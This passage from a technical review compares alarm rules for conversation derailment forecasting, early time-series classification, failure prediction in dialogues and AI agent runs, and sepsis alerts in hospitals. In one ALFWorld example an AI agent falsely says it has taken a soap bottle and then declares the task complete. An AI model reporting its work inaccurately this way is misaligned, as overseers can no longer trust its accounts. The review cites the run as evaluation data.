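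Kim and colleagues tuned the higher cut-off on test data, which they present as an advantage that a designer would not have in practice. The advantage is probably slight, because they used the test data to match a false alarm rate, not to find the cut-off with the best recall, and a designer could match the rate approximately with validation data.

The gap of 0.9 points is about as large as the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.8 points for deferral and 0.9 for the higher cut-off. But when Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison for every *τ* from 1 to 9, deferral was always more accurate than a cut-off with a similar false alarm rate, by between 0.6 and 1.1 points. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on a lucky choice of *τ*, although the nine comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same models and test discussions.

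At *τ* = 2, deferral comes close to the students' performance, with a recall of 55.4% compared with their 55.6%, and a false alarm rate of 19.0% compared with their 15.6%. A high fixed cut-off also comes close, with a recall of 53.9% and a false alarm rate of 18.8%. The students' results are from a much smaller sample, and two more false alarms would have raised their rate to 20%. It is therefore unclear whether they did anything that a stricter cut-off could not.

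A comparison with random deferral shows that the simulated replies carry some information. When the program ignored the simulation and deferred at random, with the same overall probability as the real rule, recall was about the same but the false alarm rate was 3.5 points higher. Kim and colleagues also tried deferring whenever the versions of Gemma2 from the five training runs disagreed about the estimate. This had almost no effect, with a false alarm rate of 33.2% and a recall of 75.0%.

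Replacing the current estimate with simulated ones did not help either. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) generated five continuations of each discussion, classified each one and took a majority vote. This improved accuracy by 4 to 7 points on the Wikipedia data. But they made only one forecast per discussion, just before the last comment, which requires knowing when the discussion will end. When Kim and colleagues adapted the method to a program that checks after every comment, averaging the simulated estimates and taking a majority vote both raised more false alarms than using the original estimate.

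On the Wikipedia collection, raising the cut-off worked better than deferral. The tuned cut-off had a false alarm rate of 33.5% and a recall of 72.6%, compared with 35.3% and 71.6% for deferral. The published figures for deferral are slightly inconsistent, since an accuracy of 69.2% and a recall of 71.6% imply a false alarm rate of about 33%. Even at that lower rate, deferral has no clear advantage.

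Kim and colleagues attribute this to the filtering of the Wikipedia data, which left few discussions that become tense and then recover. This is plausible, but deferral can also help when the comment that sets off the alarm is polite. For example, in a Wikipedia discussion about Kepler's third law, an editor deleted a section that someone else had written and added, "I hope you won't take this as confrontational." Gemma2's estimate rose to 0.53, above the cut-off for that collection. All ten simulated replies were calm, and nearly all of them assured the editor that there were no hard feelings. The real reply was also civil.

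### Does the rule anticipate recovery?

Kim and colleagues report that tension fell just after 83.5% of deferrals on the Change My View test data, compared with 55.3% of all the moments at which the fixed cut-off would have raised an alarm. They take this as evidence that the rule anticipates recovery.

But "tension" here means Gemma2's own estimate. The rule defers the alarm when Gemma2 gives lower estimates after most simulated replies, and the test is whether Gemma2 also gives a lower estimate after the real reply. A high success rate shows that the simulated replies resemble real ones in the ways that affect Gemma2's estimates, but it doesn't show that the participants calmed down.

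The measure also counts some failures as successes. In the Christianity discussion, the estimate fell from 0.65 to 0.47 after the deferral, but an attack followed two comments later. In the benchmark by Tran and colleagues, Gemma2's estimate similarly rose above the cut-off and fell back in about 13% of the discussions that ended in an attack. Kim and colleagues also leave out cases in which the next comment was the attack, where waiting did the most immediate harm.

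The final outcomes test deferral without relying on Gemma2's assessments. Deferral can only cancel alarms that the fixed cut-off would have raised, so the changes in recall and false alarm rate show how the discussions with cancelled alarms ended. About 50% of them ended in an attack, compared with 69% of all discussions that triggered an alarm under the fixed cut-off.

| How the alarms were cancelled | Cancelled alarms that would have been right |
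|---|---|
| Deferral | 50% |
| Higher cut-off | 55% |
| Random deferral | 63% |

Deferral selects weaker alarms than the other two methods do, but half of the discussions whose alarms it defers still end badly. A rule that reliably recognized recoveries would cancel mostly false alarms, so this percentage would be close to zero.

Kim and colleagues also compared the wording of the replies. The next reply was more likely to contain phrases such as "people like you" and "you sound like" after the program kept an alarm, and "would argue that" or "even if you" after a deferral. This evidence is more direct than the estimates because it comes from what people wrote, but it is also selective. The list for deferrals includes "right to life" and "it was in", which have no obvious connection with politeness, and searching many three-word phrases will turn up some differences by chance.

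### When attacks are rare

Half of the test discussions end in an attack, but attacks are much rarer on the forum itself. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) report in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* that moderators removed 22,788 of about 4.2 million comments on Change My View, or 0.5%. That figure includes rule violations other than rudeness, but the share of discussions with a removal might be higher, because each discussion contains several comments. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil collected 3,421 derailing discussions from the forum and more than 600,000 in which moderators had removed nothing. This would put the share of derailing discussions at about 0.6%, although they weren't trying to measure it. It is therefore reasonable to assume that 1% of the forum's discussions end in an attack.

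The next table applies the test results to 10,000 discussions, 100 of which contain an attack.

| Alarm rule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 76 | 3,396 | 2.2% |
| Deferral | 68 | 2,643 | 2.5% |
| Higher cut-off | 67 | 2,643 | 2.5% |

Deferral now looks much better than the original cut-off, because it prevents about 750 false alarms and misses only eight more attacks. On the balanced test data, it prevented one false alarm for each additional attack it missed. But about 39 out of 40 alarms are still false, and deferral and the higher cut-off differ by fewer than two attacks in 10,000 discussions.

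The program raises so many false alarms that sending no alerts might be better. If a timely alert prevents all the harm from an attack, deferral is better than sending no alerts only when a missed attack is at least 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Above a ratio of about 98, the original cut-off is better than deferral, because the eight additional attacks that deferral misses outweigh the false alarms it avoids.

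The natural response would be a much higher cut-off. If Gemma2's estimates are calibrated on balanced data, an estimate of 0.65 means odds of 1.86 to 1 that a discussion will derail. Where only 1% of discussions derail, the odds are 99 times lower, so the same evidence gives a probability of 1.8%. For an alarm to be more likely right than wrong, Gemma2's estimate before adjusting for the 1% rate would have to exceed 0.99.

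Ordinary calm discussions may set off fewer false alarms than those in the test. But the false alarm rate would have to fall from 26.7% to about 0.7% for half of the alarms to be right at the recall achieved with deferral.

### Looking beyond the next comment

The program simulates only one reply ahead. It may raise an alarm too soon if tempers would take two comments to cool, or wait when it shouldn't if the next reply is calm but the quarrel then resumes. Looking further ahead quickly requires much more computation. At each tense moment, the program already generates ten replies and makes ten additional estimates. Simulating ten answers to each of those replies would bring the total to 110 replies, and a third step would bring it to 1,110.

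Simulating a few complete continuations would take less computation than following every branch. Ten continuations of four comments each require only 40 simulated comments. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan did something similar in one experiment, in which a model was given only the first two or four comments of a Wikipedia discussion and continued it until it judged the conversation complete. Kim and colleagues suggest full continuations for future work.

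Longer simulations would make it more important that the simulated people behave like real ones. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan found that ordinary language models rarely write offensive comments because their developers train them not to, so the researchers retrained their own model on real discussions. Kim and colleagues did the same with Llama. If some of the original politeness remains, too many simulated arguments will recover, and the program will defer the alarm too often.

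The simulation also always produces another reply, but in a real discussion one may never come. When Schluger and colleagues showed Wikipedia administrators a tense discussion with a high estimated probability of an attack, one thought the estimate was too high because the person would probably "rage quit" instead of replying. Three administrators wanted to see how old each discussion was, since a quiet one seldom starts up again. A program that could estimate the chance of silence could better estimate both the probability of an attack and the number of chances it still has to act.

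Kim and colleagues propose that a program could also use simulations to raise some alarms early, when the estimate is below the cut-off but most of the simulated replies increase it. In both of their examples, the estimate after the second comment was 0.59, just below the cut-off, and at least nine of the ten simulated replies pushed it above. An early alarm would have caught the attack in the discussion about Christianity, but it would have been a false alarm in the one about DiCaprio. The majority vote can already raise such alarms, and it had the highest false alarm rate of the rules compared.

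The program would therefore need a better way to decide when to hurry and when to wait. Kim and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, so that designers would no longer have to set *T* and *τ* by hand.

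## Learned alarm rules for time series, customer dialogues and AI agents

A program can learn an alarm rule from past sequences, so designers don't have to set a cut-off by hand. Most research on learned rules concerns early classification of time series, or labelling a recording before all of it has arrived. For example, a program might classify a pump as healthy or worn from the first part of a vibration recording. An earlier answer gives operators more time to react but is more likely to be wrong.

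Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, surveyed the field and compared its methods. They define the cost of a decision as the cost of a wrong label plus a cost of delay. In the most common version,

cost = *α* × (1 if the label is wrong, 0 if it is right) + (1 − *α*) × *t*/*T*,

where *t* is the time of the decision, *T* is the length of the full recording, and *α* is the weight on accuracy. Suppose *α* is 0.8 and the program is 70% sure of its label a quarter of the way through. Deciding then has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.29. If the program would be 90% sure halfway through and 95% sure at the end, the expected costs there are 0.18 and 0.24, so halfway is the best time to decide.

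In this problem the program can stop with either label, "healthy" or "worn", while a moderation program that forecasts attacks can only raise an alarm or keep waiting. Waiting also brings a steady penalty for delay, instead of a risk that the event comes first.

Most methods are separable, meaning that researchers first train a predictor, then keep it fixed while they train the alarm rule, which this field calls a trigger. They can therefore compare alarm rules on identical estimates, as Kim and colleagues did with deferral. End-to-end methods train one system both to predict and to decide when to raise an alarm.

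### Rules that anticipate later estimates

A fixed cut-off is myopic because it uses only the present estimate. An anticipating rule also predicts the loss from deciding later. It can learn this because the training recordings are complete, so the researchers know how each partial recording continues.

CALIMERA, an anticipating method from 2023, uses backward induction, as in the energy-buying example in the first section. The next table shows the calculation for one invented recording with four checks and *α* = 0.8.

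| Check | Confidence in the likelier label | Cost of deciding now | Cost of waiting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.19 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.22 | – | – |

The program must decide at check 4, so the calculation works backward from there. At check 3, deciding has a lower loss than waiting. At checks 1 and 2, it is better to wait and decide at check 3, for a loss of only 0.19. A rule that looked only one step ahead would have stopped too soon, at check 1.

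A live program doesn't have the later rows, so CALIMERA learns to predict the last column:

1. For every training recording, it computes the cost of deciding at the next-to-last check minus the cost of deciding at the last one. It then fits a model that predicts this difference from the class probabilities available at the time.
2. It moves back one check. The cost of waiting is now the cost of deciding at the following check, minus the value of waiting that the first model predicts there, if that value is positive. A second model learns to predict the new difference.
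3. It repeats this until it reaches the first check.
4. In use, the program stops at the first check where the predicted value of waiting is negative.

Step 2 uses a predicted value so that the rule is not trained on hindsight. Suppose deciding at check 2 costs 0.3, and deciding at check 3 will cost 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. If nothing at check 2 shows which it will be, waiting also costs 0.3 on average, so it has no advantage. Someone who could see each recording's future would wait only when the later cost was 0.1, and their average cost would be 0.2. A rule trained on these hindsight costs would overvalue waiting.

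FIRMBOUND also works backwards from the end, but produces a boundary on the evidence for each time step. It extends Wald's approach to problems with a deadline.

Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2025) trained the alarm rule by reinforcement learning in *Alert*. Their method, ALERT, divides each training recording into 20 checks and computes the outcomes of waiting and of deciding at each one. A neural network then learns to predict the total future cost of each action, and the program chooses the action with the lower predicted cost. The best-performing version receives the predicted label, the class probabilities, measures of how confident the prediction is, and the time. A designer doesn't have to specify how to combine these inputs into a rule.

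### How simple cut-offs fared

Renault and colleagues benchmarked nine published alarm rules with the same predictor. They also included a rule that stops as soon as the probability of the more likely label exceeds a threshold tuned on training data for each cost setting. They considered this rule so obvious that, to their knowledge, nobody had published it as a method.

On 77 standard datasets, with equal penalties for both kinds of error and a steady penalty for delay, four rules significantly outperformed the rest. They were the cut-off, CALIMERA and ECONOMY, which both predict the future, and Stopping Rule, which combines confidence and elapsed time without predicting the future. Always deciding at the first check, or always at the last, beat most of the published methods at seven of ten values of *α*.

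The cut-off did less well when the researchers penalized one kind of error 100 times as heavily as the other and made the penalty for delay grow exponentially. ECONOMY was then the best method overall, and the cut-off fell out of the top group, though it still did better than the researchers expected. They point out that the delay penalty rose sharply only after about 60% of the recording, by which time the program had usually become confident enough to stop. The cut-off might have done worse if the penalty had risen sooner.

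ALERT's results depend on the costs in a similar way. It had the best average rank on 30 datasets for most values of *α* when error costs were unequal and delay costs were exponential. Renault and colleagues found no significant difference between ALERT and the other rules, including the simple cut-off, when error costs were equal and the delay cost was steady.

ALERT's performance also depended on how much information it received. When it received only the confidence level that ECONOMY uses, it did worse than ECONOMY on almost 85% of the datasets at *α* = 0.8. As more inputs were added, it first matched the hand-designed rules and then outperformed them.

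### A known length and changing costs

Standard early classification assumes that every recording has the same known length *T*. Backward induction requires *T*, and both ALERT and Stopping Rule use the fraction *t*/*T* as an input, which a moderator can't calculate for a live discussion. Renault and colleagues list revocable decisions and data streams with no fixed end among the open problems.

The standard version also assumes that the costs stay the same after training. Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026), in *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes*, tested what happens when the costs change. They used synthetic recordings, kept the predictor fixed and let the alarm rules continue learning. In one test, *α* fell suddenly from 0.8 to 0.4, which made delay much more important.

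A cut-off chosen from the average of all past results adapted poorly, while one that gave older results less weight did much better. ALERT, ECONOMY and a variant of CALIMERA came closest to the reference standard, a simple cut-off that the researchers retuned at every step using the true current costs. The test therefore shows that an outdated cut-off is a problem, but it gives little reason to replace one with a more complex rule if designers can retune it.

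In another test, the penalty for some errors varied at random and was occasionally very large. ALERT and the CALIMERA variant clearly outperformed every cut-off. The variant did best, but to learn from a decision it also needs the rest of the recording. That would be a problem for a moderation program, because an alert may change how the discussion continues. ALERT needs the recording only up to its decision, but its training also requires knowing whether the decision was right. If a moderator steps in and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether there would have been one.

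### Failure alerts for dialogues and AI agents

*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies learned alarm rules to conversations and AI agent runs of varying length. The program reads each one turn by turn and can raise one alarm if it predicts failure. Raising no alarm counts as predicting success.

The data included three collections of dialogues and two of agent runs. In one run from ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent has to put a soap bottle on a countertop. It opens a cabinet that contains a bar of soap but no soap bottle and tries to take the bottle anyway, but nothing happens. Four turns later it writes that it has already taken the bottle, and soon afterwards it declares the task complete.

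To find out where the signs of failure appear, the researchers had three large language models read 100 failed runs from each collection and rate every turn's relevance to the outcome from 1 to 5. In the table, a highly relevant turn is one with an average rating of at least 4.

| Collection | Task | Runs that fail | Median turns | Highly relevant turns | Position of the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
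| PCS | Customer support | 49.8% | 53 | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| BETOLD | Booking appointments | 33.3% | 23 | 5.4% | 84% |
| Persuasion for Good | Asking for a charitable donation | 46.4% | 21 | 9.0% | 59% |
| AppWorld | AI agents using apps | 59.8% | 26 | 11.3% | 63% |
| ALFWorld | AI agents doing household tasks | 32.6% | 44 | 9.5% | 69% |

In BETOLD, the first highly relevant turn of a typical failed dialogue comes around turn 19 of 23. An alarm at turn 10 would have to be based on much weaker evidence. Waiting for strong evidence can be valuable in such dialogues, but it leaves little time to help.

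The language models could see the whole run when they rated the turns, so they may have noticed things that would have meant little at the time. A person who rated 50 of the runs found a similar pattern. The agent runs also come from particular models, and stronger agents may fail in different ways. For ALFWorld, the researchers avoided the strongest models because they rarely fail.

The usual way to train a predictor is to cut each run off after every turn and label each piece with the final outcome. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard did this with discussions, and the approach has the same weakness here, because the polite opening of a failed support chat gets the label "failure". Baidya and colleagues therefore added a second source of information, which they trained as follows:

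1. One network gives every turn a risk score, and another gives every turn a weight. The weights add up to 1 over the run.
2. The weighted average of the scores must predict whether the whole run failed. To do this well, the networks have to put most of the weight on the turns that distinguish failures from successes, although nobody has labelled those turns.
3. The weights depend on the complete run, so a third network learns to approximate them from the turns so far.
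4. Multiplying each turn's score by its approximate weight gives its contribution. A final network combines the ten largest contributions so far with the ordinary estimate and the time, and produces the probability of failure, *p*.

With a fixed cut-off, the best accuracy on customer support rose from 69.5% with the ordinary estimate to 81.3% with the combined one.

### Scoring a whole range of alarm rules

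Baidya and colleagues tried many settings of each method and plotted accuracy against the average point in the run at which its alarms came. They then computed the hypervolume, a score from 0 to 1 that is high if a method offers both early alarms and accurate ones. This let them compare methods without choosing one balance between early and accurate alarms.

Suppose one setting is 60% accurate and raises its alarms 10% of the way through the run. It is better than any rule that is both less accurate and later, and those rules fill a rectangle with an area of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A second setting is 80% accurate and raises its alarms halfway through, so its rectangle has an area of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The rectangles overlap by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The hypervolume is the total area they cover, 0.54 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.64.

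A useless rule can score well. One that raises an alarm on the first turn of every run would score about 0.32 on BETOLD and 0.57 on AppWorld, if the test runs fail as often as the full collections do. The average alarm time excludes runs without an alarm, so the researchers checked separately that the methods with good scores were not simply missing more failures.

### A learned rule that beats the cut-off, and two that don't

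The paper's own alarm rule, *α*-STOP, is a neural network that decides after every turn whether to raise the alarm or wait. It receives *p*, the ordinary estimate, the ten contributions, the time and a numerical summary of the dialogue so far. *α* is also an input, so a designer can ask for earlier or more accurate alarms without retraining the network. The network first learns to imitate fixed cut-offs tuned for different values of *α*, and then improves by reinforcement learning.

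The next table gives the hypervolume on each collection. The first four rules use the same predictor, while the end-to-end system has no separate predictor.

| Collection | Fixed cut-off | ALERT | FIRMBOUND | *α*-STOP | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.669 | 0.734 | 0.568 |
| BETOLD | 0.511 | 0.361 | 0.410 | 0.584 | 0.445 |
| Persuasion for Good | 0.675 | 0.585 | 0.609 | 0.757 | 0.623 |
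| AppWorld | 0.712 | 0.680 | 0.701 | 0.744 | 0.694 |
| ALFWorld | 0.887 | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.775 |

*α*-STOP has the highest score on all five collections. Baidya and colleagues summarize its advantage as 3–42% over the best earlier learned rules, but its advantage over the fixed cut-off, a stronger competitor than either of those rules, is 1–14%. On ALFWorld, the advantage over the fixed cut-off is 1% and the confidence intervals overlap.

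The fixed cut-off, the simplest alternative, also beat two of the three rules trained on top of this predictor, ALERT and FIRMBOUND, on all five collections. With the ordinary estimate in place of *p*, the cut-off again beat ALERT on all five and lost to FIRMBOUND only on BETOLD.

The way the researchers adapted the two methods may explain some of this. Both were built to choose between two labels, but here they could only raise an alarm or wait. ALERT also needs separate training for each value of *α*, so it had only 11 settings. The fixed cut-off, FIRMBOUND and *α*-STOP each had 100, from which the researchers kept up to 11 that together gave a high score. But the number of settings can't explain FIRMBOUND's losses. Its boundary can change over time or stay constant, so with a perfect fit and the right objective it should do at least as well as a fixed cut-off. It probably lost because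 its boundaries are harder to estimate from limited data, or because it minimizes a cost that doesn't match the hypervolume.

The training objective for ALERT, *α*-STOP and the end-to-end system is flawed when the only possible action is an alarm, because it penalises every turn of waiting, even in a run that is going well. With *α* = 0.3, the penalty for staying silent through a successful run of the nominal length is 0.7, while the penalty for a false alarm on the first turn is only slightly more than 0.3, so the objective favours the false alarm. Penalising waiting makes sense in early classification, where the program could have stopped early with the label "success". When it can only raise an alarm, it must stay silent to the end to predict success correctly. The problem disappears when *α* is high, but five of ALERT's 11 settings have an *α* below 0.5.

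The researchers also tried a fixed cut-off with a different predictor. After every turn, they asked large language models from late 2025 for the probability of failure and raised the alarm when it exceeded a constant. With the best model for each collection, this method scored higher than the fixed cut-off on *p* for customer support, persuasion and AppWorld, but lower than *α*-STOP on all five collections. One of the models, GPT-5.2, cost one to three cents per turn, at least 1,100 times as much as the researchers' program.

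### Better timing or more information?

*α*-STOP receives much more information than the fixed cut-off, so its higher scores may come from that information rather than from better timing. To separate the two effects, Baidya and colleagues trained a version that received only *p*, the time and *α*.

| Collection | Fixed cut-off on *p* | *α*-STOP with *p* and time only | Full *α*-STOP |
|---|---|---|---|
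| PCS | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.734 |
| BETOLD | 0.511 | 0.408 | 0.584 |
| Persuasion for Good | 0.675 | 0.708 | 0.757 |
| AppWorld | 0.712 | 0.719 | 0.744 |
| ALFWorld | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.896 |

On BETOLD, the restricted version is much worse than the cut-off it first learned to imitate. It is better on the other four collections, but only the gain on customer support is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The four gains are 22% to 45% of full *α*-STOP's advantage. The rest of that advantage, and all of it on BETOLD, depends on the additional inputs.

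The additional inputs could help *α*-STOP time its alarms. A summary of the dialogue might show that the customer is about to leave, which makes waiting riskier, or that the agent is about to test a solution, which makes the next turn informative. But the inputs could also just improve its estimate of whether the run will fail.

The results for accuracy suggest that better estimates are at least part of the answer. On customer support, the restricted version reached at most 80.1%. Adding the ordinary estimate and the ten contributions raised this to 87.7%. A fixed cut-off on a score computed from only the contributions and the time reached 89.0%. This rule also had a higher best accuracy than full *α*-STOP on BETOLD, AppWorld and ALFWorld, though on the first two by less than a percentage point. Its alarms came too late for a good hypervolume, but its accuracy shows that *p* had lost useful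 information from its inputs, and *α*-STOP could recover some of it.

The fairest test would compare *α*-STOP with a fixed cut-off applied to the output of a predictor trained on all the same inputs. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much a learned alarm rule would add to an improved predictor.

### Learning prediction and timing together

The end-to-end system did worse than the fixed cut-off on all five collections. It received the dialogue summary and the time, and had to learn from the final cost of each run both what failure looks like and when to act. After a false alarm, the cost doesn't show whether the system misjudged the risk or should have waited one more turn. A separate predictor has an easier task, because a failed run of 53 turns provides 53 labelled examples.

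The comparison somewhat favoured *α*-STOP, which began by imitating cut-offs, while the end-to-end system started from scratch. Baidya and colleagues also trained *α*-STOP without the imitation stage, for as many steps as the end-to-end system. This version scored 0.635 on customer support and 0.471 on BETOLD, below the fixed cut-off on both, but it beat the end-to-end system on every collection. The separate predictor was therefore useful even without the imitation stage.

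Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, found the opposite in many of their tests. They used synthetic recordings containing a digit-shaped pattern and changed them over 100 rounds while the programs kept learning. The table shows the average cost on new recordings (lower is better) for three end-to-end systems and for ALERT with both its predictor and its alarm rule updated.

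| What changes | ALERT | DQeND | ELECTS | EARLIEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern gradually moves towards the end | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Noise gradually increases | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| The pattern suddenly jumps towards the end | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The meaning of the labels changes at random times | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

End-to-end systems won seven of the 12 comparisons. Their advantage was largest when the pattern gradually moved. A program then has to change its predictions and timing together, learning to recognize the pattern in its new position and to wait until it appears. In a separable system, the alarm rule gives the predictor no feedback about which moments matter.

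The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. The programs in the synthetic test received 500 new labelled recordings in each round, 50,000 in total, whereas the persuasion collection has only 813 dialogues for training. ALERT also had to divide the new recordings between its predictor and its alarm rule, so each learned from half as many. ELECTS learns directly from the labels, with a penalty for late decisions, instead of using reinforcement learning, so it doesn't have to infer what went wrong from a single final score. Baidya and colleagues did not test such a system, so their results are evidence against only one way of learning the two tasks together.

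## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to 4% higher mortality. Many hospitals therefore run a program that recalculates every patient's risk from the electronic record, often every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a fixed cut-off. At that rate, a patient who stays for two days gets 192 scores. Nobody knows at admission how long the stay will last or whether sepsis will develop, so the horizon is unknown, as it is in online discussions.

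A false alarm takes up staff time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. It also contributes to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alerts because most of them are false. The single-decision rule uses the same loss *F* for every false alarm, however many came before it, but in a hospital each additional false alarm can also make correct alerts less useful.

### The first Epic model

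In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, and the cut-off was 6.

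The score reached the cut-off in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. Of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, the model detected 843 and missed 1,709, a recall of 33%. Precision was 12% and the false alarm rate was 17%. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 detected patients without the model's help, so about one alerted hospitalization in 38 gave staff a chance to correct a delay.

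Epic replied that a higher cut-off would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would produce fewer false positives, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher cut-off would also have lowered recall, which was already only 33%. The research team also considered Epic's definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, too imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

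### Version 2 at five health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations used it, while more than 100 still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including emergency department visits that did not lead to admission. To make the sites comparable, the study used a cut-off for each that gave a recall of 60%.

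| Health system | Cut-off | False alarm rate | Precision | Median lead time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 7.3 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% | 10.3 |
| Emory | 37 | 6% | 25% | 1.9 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% | 4.2 |

Version 2 outperformed the original at every site. At Michigan, its false alarm rate was the same as in the 2021 study, but its recall was almost twice as high. Some of that gain may come from differences between the studies. They defined sepsis differently, and Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers such early scores unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, recall there falls from 60% to 42%.

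The cut-offs in the table range from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. The scores also aren't probabilities (a score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk), so a hospital can't derive its cut-off from *F*/(*F* + *M*) without first calibrating them.

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. A cut-off of 9, which balanced recall against false alarms, gave a recall of 82%, a false alarm rate of 19% and a precision of 11%. Precision was about 6–7% under two other common definitions of sepsis. No cut-off gave a precision above 50%.

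### Judging each patient or each score

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the same scores at the patient level and at the prediction level. They used version 2 without local training, with a cut-off of 25, on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of these hospitalizations.

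The first analysis used one score per hospitalization: the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for the others. The model caught 650 of the 1,049 sepsis cases, a recall of 62%. It also raised false alarms in about 3,830 of the 30,902 hospitalizations without sepsis, a false alarm rate of 12.4%. Precision was therefore 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct one.

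They then judged the model every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Precision fell to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

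Suppose a patient's score is above the cut-off at 20 hourly checks in a row, and sepsis begins an hour after the last one. The patient counts as one correct alarm if each patient is judged once. If each hourly check is judged separately, the last eight are correct and the first 12 are false alarms, even though the patient did develop sepsis.

The results from Wong, Currey and colleagues separate the effect of counting every score from that of requiring sepsis to begin soon. The table shows precision at the same cut-offs as before.

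| Health system | Each visit judged once | Each score, sepsis at any later time | Each score, sepsis within 12 hours | Each score, sepsis within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 13% | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Oregon | 26% | 26% | 4% | 2% |
| Emory | 25% | 14% | 5% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 24% | 5% | 2% |

Counting every score reduced precision substantially only at Emory. The large drop at all four sites comes from the time limit, under which an alert 13 hours before sepsis counts as a false alarm. The low precision in the hourly evaluation by Tuttle and colleagues probably has a similar cause.

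The more relevant evaluation depends on what staff do with an alert. If an alert puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, it makes sense to judge each stay once. If staff must re-examine the patient after every alert, the figures for individual scores better reflect their workload. For the original model, Patient Safety Solutions reports that clinicians who reassessed patients at every score above 6 would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours.

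Tuttle and colleagues warn that judging each stay once can also make a model look better than it is. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. Earlier alarms for patients who developed sepsis did not affect the results, because only the last eight hours before sepsis counted.

### Alerts after treatment has begun

An alert can come before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis and still be too late to help, because a doctor may already have recognized the infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem using the original Epic model and 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the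 criteria.

| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis, a precision of 5% is about what a hospital would get by choosing patients at random. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could reflect a doctor's suspicion. But the comparison may somewhat understate the model's performance, because half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours. The others typically stayed for more than three days, so they may have had many more chances to get a high score before any treatment.

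Version 2 seems to depend less on what doctors have already noticed. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. The median lead time fell more at some sites, from 10.3 to 3.4 hours in Oregon, where about a quarter of the correct alerts gave no lead time. The alerts were live during this study, so some may have prompted the orders that define a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

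Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They found no loss of accuracy when they excluded scores recorded after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. But the model was trained on a definition of sepsis that sets onset at the time of the culture or antibiotics, so this test excludes almost nothing. Excluding scores recorded after the first lactate order is more informative, and it lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

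### A score that rewards good timing

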